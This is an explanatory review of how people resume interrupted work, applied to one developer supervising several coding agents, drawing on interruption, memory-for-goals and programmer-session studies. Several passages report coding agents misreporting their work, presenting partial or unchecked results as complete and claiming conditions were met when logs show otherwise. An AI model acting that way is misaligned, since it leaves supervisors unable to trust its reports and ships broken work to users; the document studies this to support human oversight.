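# Resuming and switching between tasks when one person supervises several software agents

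## What happens when one person moves between several working agents?

A software agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a multi-step task, such as changing code and running the tests, with little help. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, similarly define an agent as a program that plans and acts on its own using tools, which excludes programs that only finish the line a developer is typing. Since an agent can work unattended for a while, the person who started it has time to start another. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly run several agents at once, and they often said they did not want to sit idle while a single agent finished.

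A person supervising several agents briefs one, checks another and comes back to the first. At each return, they have to work out what they asked for, what has happened since and what to tell the agent next. The time this takes limits how many agents one person can oversee. Studies of people supervising software agents are few, small and mostly from 2026, so much of what researchers know about the time lost to switching comes from older work on interrupted programmers, office staff and robot operators.

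### Three sessions and an hour away

A developer might have three sessions open. A session is one agent's continuing run on one task, with its own conversation and history. One agent is changing a worksheet generator so that line breaks survive in both the on-screen preview and the exported PDF, another is looking for a bug in the server code, and the third is writing tests. This example combines two illustrations. Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026) use the worksheet generator in *Omo* to introduce a tool they built for returning to agents' work, and Long and colleagues describe a developer with sessions much like the other two.

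The developer is the supervisor, the person who assigns work to agents, answers their questions and judges their results. She tells the worksheet agent what she wants, leaves for a meeting and returns an hour later. That hour is her time away, the time between leaving a session and coming back to it. Time away is counted separately for each session, so it would still have been an hour if she had skipped the meeting and worked on the server bug at her desk.

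When the supervisor returns to the worksheet session, the agent has reported that the job is done, but it has fixed the line breaks only in the preview, and the PDF still loses them. To get the job finished, she has to remember that she asked for both fixes, see from the changed files that the agent made only one, and write an instruction for the PDF. Meanwhile, the agent working on the server bug has stopped to ask her a question, and she doesn't know that yet.

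*Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) describes two delays around an interruption. The interruption lag is the short interval between an alert, such as a ringing phone, and turning to the interrupting task. A person can use it to fix in mind what to do on coming back. The resumption lag is the interval between leaving the interrupting task and taking up the old one again. For a supervisor, it runs from coming back to a session to the first useful action on it. The developer could read "done", type a thank-you and close the window in three seconds, but that quick return would not be useful if the PDF still lost its line breaks.

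There is no reliable figure for how often agents report unfinished work as done. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 logged sessions of developers working with coding agents, and used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. In 22.58% of those episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by presenting a partial or unchecked result as complete. In a little over a quarter of the misreports, the agent claimed to have met a condition set by the developer when the log showed it hadn't. Because the 22.58% is a share of corrections, it doesn't show how often misreports occur per session, and it leaves out those the developer never noticed.

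Hidden tests can catch some of what people overlook. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports an experiment on coding agents in which a fixed message stands in for the supervisor. It defines "silent misses" as requests that a model submitted as complete but that failed tests it could not see. The experiment gives little reason to expect agents to find these misses unaided, since the checks available to them, such as running their own tests or asking another model for a review, fell far short of the hidden tests. For now, the person who returns to an agent's work still has to catch many of these misses.

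At that point she lacks situation awareness, that is, knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. According to IEEE's reference page *Situational Awareness*, Mica Endsley formally defined the idea in 1995, and its three parts are usually treated as levels. The developer reaches the first, perception, when she reads "done" and sees a list of changed files. She reaches comprehension when she realises that none of those files relates to PDF export, so the request is only half met. Projection would be seeing that if she accepts the result, this agent will sit idle and the one writing tests may go on to treat the broken export as correct. Terminal output makes perception easy, but comprehension and projection take thought.

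### How long an agent can go without her

Three more terms come from research on people who control several robots at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagine a simple robot that drives in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time, or neglect tolerance, is how long it keeps making acceptable progress without anyone attending to it. Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it at each visit before it can work alone again. Fan-out is the number of robots, or agents, that one person can keep usefully busy. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, say that robots with longer neglect times and shorter interaction times allow a higher fan-out.

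These ideas apply fairly well to software agents, though the numbers from robot studies do not. In the developer's case, the interaction time for the worksheet session is the time she spends on her return reading the message, checking the files, remembering the PDF and writing the correction. The session's neglect time is harder to determine. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot can close in on its target at full speed while driving into a dead end, so that it looks effective while it is losing ground. The worksheet agent may have finished the preview after ten minutes and never turned to the export. Its useful neglect time would then have been ten minutes, though to the developer in her meeting it looked like an hour.

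Fan-out is also easy to mistake for the number of windows on the screen. In *The Flow Is Gone*, Danjou describes working at the software company Mergify with seven terminals open at once: two on the company's main code, one on documentation, one on a command-line tool and three on side projects. Each is partway through a task and waiting for him to answer a question, approve a command or give the next instruction. Taken literally, this means he has seven open sessions but no busy agents at that moment. Among the people Long and colleagues interviewed, the most common setup was three at once, and even there, some people periodically found that an agent had been waiting on an unanswered question.

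### Still running, easy to find, hard to understand

A supervisor who comes back to an agent needs the agent's process to be running, and has to find the right session and understand it. Hapuarachchi and Edwards argue that existing tools tend to treat these three separate problems as one.

Execution continuity means that the process keeps running when the person closes the window or walks away. Terminal multiplexers such as tmux have long provided this by keeping a command-line program running after its window closes. Workspace recognition means finding the relevant piece of work again. Session lists and clear names help. Another tool gives each project a room with desks, either inside Minecraft or in a code editor, and its two creators hope it will help too. Context recovery means reconstructing the goal, the relevant change and a sensible next instruction.

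The developer has no trouble with execution continuity or workspace recognition, since her agent ran throughout the meeting and its terminal is where she left it. She is stuck on context recovery, and improving the other two would not help her. Hapuarachchi and Edwards found their own tool still showing "working" at a desk where the agent had already reported that it was done. They concluded that a status label should prompt a person to look and should never be treated as a verdict. But even an up-to-date label would not have helped with the worksheet job, because it would have wrongly shown "done".

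The distinction between finding and remembering comes from two people describing a tool they built for themselves. They say they have no evidence yet that it helps anyone else, and their comparison study is still only planned. Other people's complaints give the distinction modest support. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues described concentrating on one window and then finding that they "couldn't remember or even find" the instructions given in the first. These are separate problems, because making instructions easier to find would not help the developer remember them. Long and colleagues also surveyed 16 other developers before trying out their own supervision tool. Eleven found concurrent sessions hard to track, eleven spent effort reconstructing progress, and fifteen had difficulty reconstructing the decisions their agents had made. The difference between eleven and fifteen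 is weak evidence, because all 16 worked at one company, 15 rated themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel, and nobody timed anything.

Hapuarachchi and Edwards also claim that no existing tool helps a person rebuild the intent behind a piece of work. That is probably too strong, since people who used Long and colleagues' tool reported that recovering context became easier. The problem is an old one that robot researchers also faced. Olsen and Goodrich use the term context acquisition for the time an operator needs to understand a robot's situation after switching to it, and they expected this time to rise with the number of robots. They thought it was probably the largest contributor to the upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robot, but they had not measured this and said they had only begun to study the problem.

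### Coming back to work that someone else has carried on

Much of the research on interruption concerns people who come back to their own work and find it where they left it. In Trafton and colleagues' experiment, 17 employees of the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington planned simulated tank missions, broke off for another task and then returned. The software moved the cursor to a corner and deactivated the windows to hide where each participant had stopped. But nobody else had worked on the mission in the meantime, so a participant who remembered the last step could continue from there.

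The developer last saw the worksheet generator an hour ago, and remembering it perfectly would not tell her that the preview now works. With agents, as Hapuarachchi and Edwards put it, "the interruption is built in", because the work continues and changes while the person is elsewhere. She still needs to remember her request, because unless she scrolls back through the conversation, she has nothing else to check the result against. So she has to remember the original goal, find out the current state of the work, and keep the two separate.

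A person who switches to another agent also has to understand work they didn't do themselves. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One compared agent-written code to handwriting, since people read their own much faster than anybody else's. Another wanted to make a tiny change, something like a font size, but first spent quite a while understanding the code "because I didn't write it". These developers rarely watched their agents work, so they often looked at the code closely for the first time when they reviewed it afterwards. Later reviews weren't much shorter, because an agent sent back to fix one thing might have changed others, and some developers felt they had to read everything again.

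Reviewing a colleague's code has some of the same trouble, which teams usually handle by asking the colleague. A supervisor can also ask an agent why it did something, but one interviewee estimated that the answer is wrong about a tenth of the time and sounds just as confident when it is. Danjou describes a bug that got through review when he was supervising a single agent. The agent built a feature for Mergify and assumed that another part of the product would always be switched on. The assumption did not show in the changed lines, Danjou and his team missed it in review, and customers who had that part switched off ran into the bug.

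In the theory that Trafton and colleagues work from, people act on whichever goal is most active in memory, and that remains the most recent goal unless a cue brings back an older one. Their participants had one task to suspend and one task that interrupted it. A supervisor has several suspended tasks, often in the same code and described in similar words, and each session she visits also interrupts all the others. The experiment did not involve supervising agents, but it is a natural inference that she will tend to carry the goal of the last session into the next.

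Suppose the developer reads the changed files, finds nothing about the export, and correctly tells the agent that the PDF still drops its line breaks and that it should leave the preview alone. Then she opens the server session, where a question has gone unanswered for most of an hour, and starts reading it while still thinking about the PDF export.

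## Why does an interrupted task take time to resume?

The developer has opened the server session, but she is still thinking about the PDF export. Much of the later research on interruptions builds on an explanation in *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002). The paper uses "goal" to mean any intention to get something done, such as finishing a feature or pressing the next button.

Many earlier theories treated goals as a stack, a store in which the newest item lies on top and removing it exposes the one beneath. If memory worked like that, dealing with the server bug would automatically return the developer to the worksheet job where she left off. Altmann and Trafton argue that researchers adopted the stack as a simplification and then began to treat it as a fact about the mind. They propose instead that people keep goals in ordinary memory, where goals fade and interfere with each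 other like anything else people try to remember.

### How a goal fades

In their model, every goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what a person does. One part of activation reflects the goal's history, and the model approximates it as

ln(n/√T)

where n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, T is the number of seconds since they first formed it, and ln is the natural logarithm. While the person concentrates on the goal, n climbs quickly and activation rises. Once they turn to something else, only T grows, and activation falls.

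Suppose the developer, while typing her request, forms the goal of keeping the line breaks in the PDF and thinks of it four times in ten seconds. With n = 4 and T = 10, √T is about 3.16, n/√T is about 1.26, and the activation is 0.24. She then spends ten minutes on something else without thinking of the PDF. n is still 4 but T is 610, so √T is about 24.7, n/√T is about 0.16, and the activation has dropped to −1.82. Activation has no units and matters only in comparison with that of her other goals, so a negative value doesn't mean that she has lost the goal.

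Nearly half of that drop comes in the first minute, when activation falls to −0.74. To keep the goal's activation at 0.24 for the whole ten minutes, she would have had to think of the goal 27 more times, about once every 22 seconds, while doing other work.

This formula is probably less accurate over ten minutes. In their later experiment, Trafton and colleagues say that it fits behaviour reasonably well up to a few tens of seconds, and that a fuller equation may do better beyond that. The fuller equation adds up a contribution from each time the person thought of the goal, and each contribution shrinks with the square root of its age. The short formula assumes that those times are spread evenly over the goal's life, which can't be true of a goal that someone hasn't thought about for ten minutes. If the developer thought of the PDF 10, 7.5, 5 and 2.5 seconds before leaving, the fuller equation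 gives 0.57 when she leaves and −1.82 ten minutes later. That is a drop of 2.4, compared with 2.1 from the short formula.

Both figures are calculated, not measured by watching people return to work after ten minutes. Altmann and Trafton tested their model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a pile of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To solve it, players have to postpone some moves until others have cleared the way. In Altmann and Trafton's worked example, a player has to remember a postponed move for five to ten seconds.

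### Why the wrong goal comes to mind

A faint goal causes trouble mainly when other goals compete with it. Altmann and Trafton call this competition the interference level and define it as the expected activation of the strongest goal other than the one the person wants. Suppose the developer has spent thirty seconds on the server bug and thought of it four times. By the same formula, that goal's activation is −0.31, well above the neglected PDF goal's −1.82, so she will usually keep working on the bug. Activation also fluctuates at random, so the stronger goal doesn't always determine what she does.

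The positions are reversed when she first opens the server session after her meeting. She can change that by concentrating on the bug, but this takes time. Under the model's assumptions, a person can call a goal to mind about ten times a second, and Trafton and colleagues estimate that players of the puzzle needed a second or two to fix each new goal in memory. More concentration isn't always better, because a strongly built-up goal is also more likely to come to mind later, when the person wants a different one.

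Concentration alone won't bring back an old goal once newer ones have become more active. According to Altmann and Trafton, the person needs a cue, which is something in the surroundings or in their own thoughts that adds activation to the goal. In the example, a cue for the PDF would have to add more than 1.5 to make that goal more active than the server bug. For a cue to work in this model, the person must have had it and the goal in mind together before leaving the task, and must notice it again on returning. The cue should also point to few other goals.

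The developer's own message asking for line breaks "in the preview and the PDF" would meet all of these conditions if she scrolled up to it. The word "done" at the bottom of the window would not, because she sees it in every session and it doesn't remind her of any particular one. Long practice can also supply cues, since each step of a familiar routine reminds a person of the next. Altmann and Trafton point out that this fails when the right next step changes between attempts, as it does in their puzzle. Practice is also unlikely to help much with agents, which seldom stop at the same place twice.

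A person can also forget to return to a task at all. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the account to remembering to carry out an intention later, and fits a model to data from a 1990 experiment. If the developer had meant to check the server session before her meeting, the unanswered question there is an example of this kind of forgetting.

### The seconds before leaving

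The experiment on simulated tank missions tested whether people use the interruption lag to prepare. Eight of the 17 participants got a warning, a small window showing a pair of eyes that flashed on the screen. The mouse and keyboard then stopped responding for eight seconds before the software moved these participants to the other task. The other nine moved to it immediately, without warning. The interrupting task lasted about 30 seconds and involved classifying aircraft on a radar-like display as hostile or neutral. Each participant had three 20-minute sessions with ten interruptions per session, and talked aloud throughout so that the researchers could hear whether they were preparing to return to the tank mission.

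Nobody had told the participants to prepare for resuming the task, but those who got a warning made preparatory remarks at an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for the others. In 62% of these remarks, people told themselves what to do on their return, such as reducing a tank's munitions to get under its weight limit. In the other 38%, they repeated the current state of the task, such as the distance still to travel. Of all the remarks, 79% concerned something visible on the screen.

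In the first session, people who were warned before an interruption resumed about four seconds sooner than those who weren't, but the warning period itself lasted eight seconds. By the second session the difference was no longer reliable, because the people without a warning had learned to resume faster. Trafton and colleagues suggest that a warning period of one or two seconds might work just as well, but they didn't test one. The groups, of eight and nine people, were too small to rule out a smaller benefit that lasted into the later sessions.

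Timing in this experiment stopped at the first click or key press after the interruption, even if that action was wrong or did not advance the task.

### Longer and harder interruptions

If goals fade, longer interruptions should make people slower to resume, but for years experiments didn't show this. In 1989, Gillie and Broadbent interrupted a computer game for 30 seconds in one experiment and for two and three-quarter minutes in another, and neither interruption harmed performance afterwards. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, thought that such studies had used measures too coarse to detect a short delay in resuming. They also suspected that the interruptions were so long that most of the fading was over before anyone measured it. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) had already found that people solving a puzzle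 related to the Tower of Hanoi were slower to make their next move after an 18-second interruption than after a 6-second one.

Monk and colleagues ran three experiments in which students programmed a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds the screen switched to another task, usually following a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse, and then back. In the first experiment, 12 students were interrupted for 3, 8 or 13 seconds at a time. They took 1.55 seconds on average to make their first click after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when they weren't interrupted. The delay grew by about 0.03 seconds for each extra second of interruption.

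The second experiment, with usable data from 11 participants, extended the interruptions to as long as 58 seconds. The average delay before resuming rose from about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption to about 1.8 seconds after a 58-second one. The delays closely fit a logarithmic curve that began to flatten somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. People also made more mistakes after longer interruptions. About 2% of their first clicks departed from their usual sequence after 3 seconds away, and about 10% did after 38 or 58 seconds.

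In the third experiment, 36 students were split into three groups. During interruptions, one group looked at a blank screen, another followed the aeroplane, and the third listened to a letter every 1.6 seconds and judged whether it came earlier or later in the alphabet than the one before. Their average delays in resuming were 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds. Each extra second of interruption added about 0.04 seconds for the letter group and about 0.01 for the blank-screen group. Monk and colleagues infer that people rehearse their goal when they have attention to spare and that demanding work prevents this, but they didn't record what anyone was thinking. The aeroplane group also showed no reliable effect of interruption length, though two earlier groups doing the same task had.

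The researchers also considered whether a build-up of old goals, rather than decay over time, had slowed people down. They favoured decay, partly because Monk had earlier found that people who were interrupted more often resumed faster, whereas a build-up of goals should make them slower. They accept that interference also contributes strongly to forgetting.

Monk and colleagues say that their results support no conclusion about interruptions longer than one minute. Extended to an hour, their curve gives a delay of about 2.6 seconds. Students in their experiments only had to remember which button to press next, and the cursor was where they had left it. A developer returning to the worksheet job needs more than that, and so do programmers returning to their own code, who often take minutes to make their first edit. Forgetting the next step can explain a second or two of delay in these experiments,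 but something else must explain the minutes programmers take.

### Remembering or reading again

Salvucci (2010) argues in *On Reconstruction of Task Context after Interruption* that people resume many tasks by looking at the task again and reconstructing what they need, and objects that nearly all theories of resumption treat it as a matter of memory. Someone returning to a half-written email, for example, may reread the last paragraph and carry on without trying to recall the sentence they had planned. Salvucci's computer models of two sample tasks show that reconstruction can account for resumption lags, but not how often people rely on it.

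The disagreement is mostly about how much people rely on recalling a goal and how much on reconstructing it. Salvucci also worked with Taatgen and Borst on a theory that includes Altmann and Trafton's account and covers everything from doing two things almost at once to spending long stretches on each. Trafton and colleagues recognised that people can reconstruct a goal from their surroundings, but concentrated on recall because earlier work suggested that people recall goals even where they could reconstruct them.

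If people resume mostly by recalling what they were doing, the lag should depend on how long they have been away, what else they have been thinking about and whether a good cue is in view. If they mostly reread, it should depend on how much there is to read and how clearly it is set out, and time away should matter little unless the task changes. The video recorder experiments favour recall, at least for small tasks. People took longer to resume after a 13-second interruption than after a 3-second one, although the screen held the same information. Rereading alone wouldn't explain that unless they read more of the screen after a longer break, which nobody measured.

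Rereading also can't recover intentions that were never written down. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player can always see where the largest disk has to end up by comparing the pegs with the finished pattern. The intermediate moves appear nowhere on the board, so the player has to remember them or work them out again. Similarly, the developer can scroll back to the request she typed, but if she also meant to test the PDF with an unusually long worksheet and never told the agent, rereading won't remind her.

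Skill may also make a difference. Oulasvirta (2006) notes that skilled programmers can build a large mental picture of a program and keep it current, even when they see the code only in pieces, and that people are very good at reactivating such knowledge when they switch tasks. That would help the developer with the parts of the worksheet generator she knows well, but it is less likely to help with code an agent wrote while she was in a meeting.

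### Switching costs and attention residue

People are also slower after a switch even when they have nothing to remember from before it. Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans (2001), in *Executive Control of Cognitive Processes in Task Switching*, ran four experiments in which participants either alternated between two tasks or repeated one. Participants classified geometric objects by different rules in two of the experiments and solved arithmetic problems using different operations in the other two. The researchers varied how familiar the tasks were, how complex the rules were, and whether a visual cue showed which task came next. Each exercise was short and completed in one go, so nobody had to return to unfinished work.

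*Task switching* (Monsell, 2003), a review of such experiments, reports that people respond substantially more slowly, and usually make more errors, immediately after a switch. Part of this effect seems to come from the previous task's mental settings persisting, and part from the time needed to set up for the new task. A chance to prepare reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. This matches the tank experiment, where even in the last session people took a little over a second longer to resume than they normally took between actions. Trafton and colleagues think this remaining delay may simply be inherent in changing tasks.

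Researchers disagree about what task-switching costs measure. *Executive Control of Thought and Action* points out that the results can be explained without a separate mental process for switching, so the delay may not be the time that such a process takes. Hazeltine (2024), in *What are we measuring when we measure task switch costs?*, finds no consensus even on what counts as a task switch. Monk and colleagues regard setting a goal aside and resuming it as fundamentally different from changing the rule for the next response. Hodgetts and Jones likewise conclude that switching costs can't account for their results, since the delay grew with the time a goal had been suspended. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate a supervisor's lost time by multiplying a switching cost from arithmetic exercises by the number of session changes.

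The organisational researcher Sophie Leroy introduced the term "attention residue" in 2009 for thoughts about one task that persist after someone has started another. In a later study, *Tasks Interrupted*, people who expected to be short of time when they returned to an interrupted task had more residue and did worse on the task that had interrupted it. Making a "ready-to-resume" plan before switching reduced the effect. A supervisor could therefore resume each session quickly and still do poor work in all of them, because part of her attention stays on the one she has just left.

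### When the task doesn't wait

The video recorder and the tank missions did not change while the participants were away, but the effects on the supervisor's memory and attention shouldn't depend on this. Her memory of her request will fade whether or not the agent is working, and newer goals will compete with it. She will also need a moment to adjust to each change of task, and some of her attention can stay on one session after she moves to the next.

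Cues carry over less reliably when the agent keeps working during the interruption. If the developer leaves while looking at a particular function, the agent may rewrite it or push it out of sight with several hundred lines of test output. She has no earlier link to a file that the agent creates during the meeting, though the meaning of a name like "pdf_export" might still remind her of the task.

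A supervisor usually decides for herself when to leave a session, so she can take a few seconds to prepare for her return. How much this helps depends on what she prepares. Repeating to herself where things stand is of little use, because the agent will soon have moved on. Planning the next action is risky for the same reason. If she plans to run the export tests, the agent may have already run or deleted them by the time she returns. A requirement for the result, such as "the PDF must keep its line breaks", is more useful to remember because it still applies however far the agent gets.

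Salvucci's account seems to fit agent supervision best, since in it people look at the task to find out where it stands. But he describes people taking in needed information again, whereas much of what an agent has done is new to its supervisor. Even without forgetting anything, she may therefore take longer to resume after an hour away than after ten minutes, because the agent has had longer to change things.

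## How long do programmers and office workers take to resume interrupted work?

In the laboratory, people returning to a task on a simulated video recorder took a second or two to resume. Programmers and office workers often need minutes, and a figure of about 23 minutes appears in newspapers, on websites and in company e-mails. All of these numbers come from people doing their own work, without agents. They are hard to compare because some studies start timing when a person returns to a task and others when the person leaves it.

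### Ten thousand programming sessions

*Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (Parnin and Rugaber, 2009) examined what programmers do between returning to their code and changing it. The study used recordings of 85 people doing their normal work. Twelve were developers at one company using the Visual Studio editor, and 73 were volunteers using Eclipse, an editor popular with Java programmers. The recordings contained about 4.5 million events, such as edits and moves from one piece of code to another.

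Parnin and Rugaber assumed that a programmer had stopped working whenever a recording showed no activity for 15 minutes or more, and they treated the activity between two such gaps as one programming session. Unlike an agent's session, a programming session ends when the person stops working. Shorter interruptions, such as a ten-minute phone call, don't end a session, so the study can't show how long programmers took to resume work after them.

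For each programming session, Parnin and Rugaber measured the edit lag, the time between returning to the task and first changing the code. They expected it to last minutes and wanted to know what happened before coding began.

Of the 9,899 sessions, 7,492 lasted at least a minute, and 5,175 of those contained an edit. Only these 5,175 have an edit lag. In the other 2,317, almost a third of the sessions that lasted at least a minute, the programmer returned to the code but left without changing anything. Parnin and Rugaber noticed that some programmers had several "dabbling sessions" like this early in the day before a long productive one.

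In sessions that included an edit, programmers made their first one within a minute only 10% of the time, and took more than half an hour about 30% of the time. Parnin and Rugaber think the programmers who took more than half an hour may have been debugging, which can take a long time before there is anything to change. Their estimates also add up to between four and nine programming sessions on a typical day, most of them an hour or shorter, so a programmer has to resume work several times a day.

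A longer version of the study, published in 2011, covers 86 programmers and adds a survey of 414. It reports the same low share of quick returns to work and concludes that programmers use several methods to recover their place.

### Finding the way back through the code

Programmers rarely resumed in the simplest way, by going straight to the last method they had edited and typing (a method is a named block of code that does one job). Only the Visual Studio recordings had enough detail to show this, so the results rest on 12 people and 1,213 sessions. In 91 of those sessions, or 7.5%, the programmer made the first edit in the last method without visiting any other, which is the source of the often-quoted 7%. In another 118, the programmer looked around elsewhere before returning to the last method. In the remaining 83%, the first edit was somewhere else.

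Programmers resumed work faster when they went back to the last method they had edited. They made their first edit within a minute in 35% of those sessions and within five minutes in 57%, compared with 16% and 41% when they had to go to other places first. Parnin and Rugaber conclude that the last edit is a good reminder when it applies, but that it seldom does. This may be because people like to stop when they have finished something, and then have no reason to return to it. Even some programmers who went back to the same method took more than 15 minutes to make an edit, perhaps because the code was complicated and they had to understand it again.

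Programmers typically looked at several places, seven on average, before changing anything. They also opened a list of tasks or bugs in 9% of the Eclipse sessions, the editor's list of errors and warnings in another 9%, and the history of past changes in 4%. In three-quarters of the sessions where they opened either list, the edit lag was over half an hour. The lists probably didn't cause the delay, since people with a lot to plan or an error that is hard to fix have more reason to open them.

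The history of changes is especially relevant to supervising agents because it can show what someone else has done. Parnin and Rugaber suggest that some programmers opened it to check whether teammates' work affected their own, and others to remind themselves of their last changes. Programmers who looked at the history were slower to start coding, but the recordings don't show why they opened it.

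Few programmers had used the editor to write down the small steps they would need to remember. In separate usage data from Eclipse for November 2008, 11,206 people opened the task list and 22 created a subtask. Programmers may have kept notes on paper or in code comments, which the editor did not record. Parnin and Rugaber suggested that editors summarise or highlight what had changed since the last session, and Parnin later tested cues for resuming work in an experiment.

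### Ten minutes, fifteen or thirty?

Later texts cite Parnin and Rugaber's study for a recovery time of 10 to 15 minutes, or of 15 to 30. The 15-minute figure in their paper comes from an earlier study by van Solingen and colleagues of interruptions at several software companies. The edit lags that Parnin and Rugaber measured varied widely, and neither range describes them well.

Based on the published shares, the median edit lag for the 12 Visual Studio developers was between 5 and 15 minutes, so 10 to 15 minutes is a possible but high estimate of their typical lag. Lags of 15 to 30 minutes were less common, occurring in 12% of sessions where the programmer returned to the last method and 18% of those where they went elsewhere first. Fewer than a fifth of the Visual Studio sessions had a lag over 30 minutes, but about 30% did across both groups, so the 73 Eclipse users must have been slower.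 This large difference is a good reason not to quote one number for programmers in general.

Edit lag is also an imperfect measure of recovery. The recordings don't show whether a person was resuming an unfinished task or starting a new one, so Parnin and Rugaber describe their figures as an upper bound on the time needed to resume. Edit lag also includes productive work done before the first edit, such as most of the 20 minutes a programmer might spend reproducing a bug.

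But edit lag can also underestimate the time taken to resume work. Timing starts with the first activity in the editor, so it leaves out time spent rereading e-mails or notes beforehand. The first edit may also be a mistake that the programmer soon undoes. These cases are probably less common than new tasks and long debugging, but they mean that edit lag is at best an upper bound on average, not in every session.

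### Where the 23 minutes come from

NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023) describes a company-wide email that recommended an app for reducing distractions. The email claimed that it takes 23 minutes and 15 seconds on average to "fully regain your focus" after a distraction. The article's writer suspected that such a precise number was nonsense. The number is real, but it isn't a measurement of focus.

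*No Task Left Behind* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), a study led by Gloria Mark at the University of California, Irvine, followed 24 employees of a company that provided computing and accounting services to bond managers. Eight were software developers, nine were analysts and seven were managers. A researcher sat with each of them for three days, went along to their meetings and timed everything they did to the second, for more than 700 hours in all. The researchers then grouped phone calls, e-mails and documents that served the same purpose into "working spheres", such as fixing a client's problem or preparing a proposal.

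People spent about 11 minutes on a working sphere before switching, and 57% of these stretches ended in an interruption. They resumed 77% of the interrupted work the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. In between, they worked in an average of 2.26 other working spheres.

The study timed how long people stayed away from a task, not how long they took to regain focus. The other numbers support this, since 2.26 working spheres at 11 minutes each come to 25 minutes, nearly the whole interval. People who went back on their own did so after about 21 minutes, while those who resumed when a colleague called or came by did so after about 62. That gap makes sense for time away, because someone who has forgotten a task may not return to it until a colleague asks. If the study had timed regaining focus, the gap would mean that being reminded of a task tripled the time needed to refocus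 on it.

The 25-minute average isn't typical, even as a measure of time away. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the times were spread, was almost 55 minutes. Since no time can be below zero, a spread more than twice the average means a few very long absences must have pulled the average up, and most returns were probably quicker. The average also leaves out work that people didn't resume that day and anything interrupted during the last hour of work.

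The figure of 23 minutes and 15 seconds appears in a Gallup interview with Mark, which The News & Advance dates to 2006, and in the slides for Mark's 2008 talk, *The Challenges of Multitasking*. Both describe 36 people, who returned to 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day. Twelve of them were probably employees of a second company, whom *Managing Currents of Work* (González and Mark, 2005) adds to the original 24. That paper reports the same average of 10 minutes and 29 seconds per working sphere that Mark gives in the interview. According to the slides, people worked in 1.92 other working spheres before resuming, so the 23 minutes and 15 seconds are also time away from the interrupted work.

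The interview may have contributed to the misunderstanding. Gallup asked, "How long does it take to get back to work after an interruption?" The question could mean how long people are away from their work or how long they need once they return to it. Mark answered it in the first sense, and added that people did about two other tasks in between. More recently, she told Cara Capuano on the university's podcast that it takes about 25 and a half minutes to "pick up that original interrupted project", and again explained that people work on other projects first.

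The 23-minute figure is also attributed to the wrong paper. You On AI's *Twenty-Three Minutes (Recovery Time)* says it became widely known after a 2008 conference paper by Mark, but that paper describes a laboratory experiment on answering e-mail and does not report the figure. By coincidence, its participants took 22.77 minutes to answer a batch of e-mails when nobody interrupted them.

Researchers also misreport each other's figures. O'Conaill and Frohlich published a study of interruptions at work in 1995. According to Parnin and Rugaber, it found that people never resumed 40% of interrupted tasks, but according to Mark and colleagues, it found that people did not resume 41% of them right away. The second figure could include tasks that people resumed later, so it doesn't show how much work was lost.

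Mark's office studies contain evidence that returning to interrupted work is hard, but it comes from people's accounts, which don't include times. One person said that "you forget what you are working on", do something else for a while and then remember. Another repeated tests because he couldn't recall which he had already run. Mark and colleagues also note that people had often opened other windows by the time they returned, which made it hard to remember even which document they had been working on.

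### After an e-mail alert

Computer logs can come closer to separating the time spent away from a task from the time needed to resume it. For *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) installed logging software on the computers of 27 people at Microsoft, including developers, researchers, managers and administrators. Over two weeks, the software recorded 2,267 hours of work, including when e-mail and instant-message alerts arrived, which windows were open and which one the person was using. If someone switched to the mail or message program within 15 seconds of an alert, Iqbal and Horvitz assumed that the alert had caused the switch.

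Iqbal and Horvitz divided the time after a person left a task into two phases. The diversion phase lasted until the person opened any of the windows they had left, on average about nine and a half minutes for e-mail alerts and eight for instant messages. The resumption phase lasted from then until the person was back at what they had been doing before, about another 16 minutes for e-mail alerts and 11 to 12 for instant messages. Iqbal and Horvitz summarise this as nearly 10 minutes on the switch, then 10 to 15 minutes before focused activity on the interrupted task.

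The second number includes more than resumption lag. People had left three task windows open on average when they answered an alert. The diversion ended when they opened any one of these, so ten minutes spent on a second document before going back to the first would count towards resuming. Iqbal and Horvitz accept that some of the time went on moving between windows. People switched windows two to three times a minute in this phase, compared with less than once a minute before the alert. They may have been looking for their place, or dealing with several small jobs while they had the chance.

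The end point of the timing is also a rough guess. The software could not detect whether people had recovered their train of thought, so Iqbal and Horvitz counted a task as resumed once someone had spent more than 15 seconds in its window. They speculate that people spent substantial further time recalling the task once they were back in the right window.

In 27% of cases, people took more than two hours to resume what they had been doing just before the alert. These cases alone would bring the average above 32 minutes, so the averages of 11 to 16 minutes must describe quicker returns, or returns to some other window. The long absences are a serious problem, since some people said in interviews that they had forgotten about the suspended task.

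The logs also show that people were slower to return to a window when other windows covered more than three-quarters of it than when at least three-quarters of it was visible. Several people said that seeing the window had prompted them to go back. But window positions weren't randomly assigned, and people may keep the work they care about most in view, which could also explain the faster returns. People who had spent 5 to 30 minutes on something before an alert typically returned to it within 5 to 15 minutes of starting to resume. Work that people had barely begun was more likely to wait for hours.

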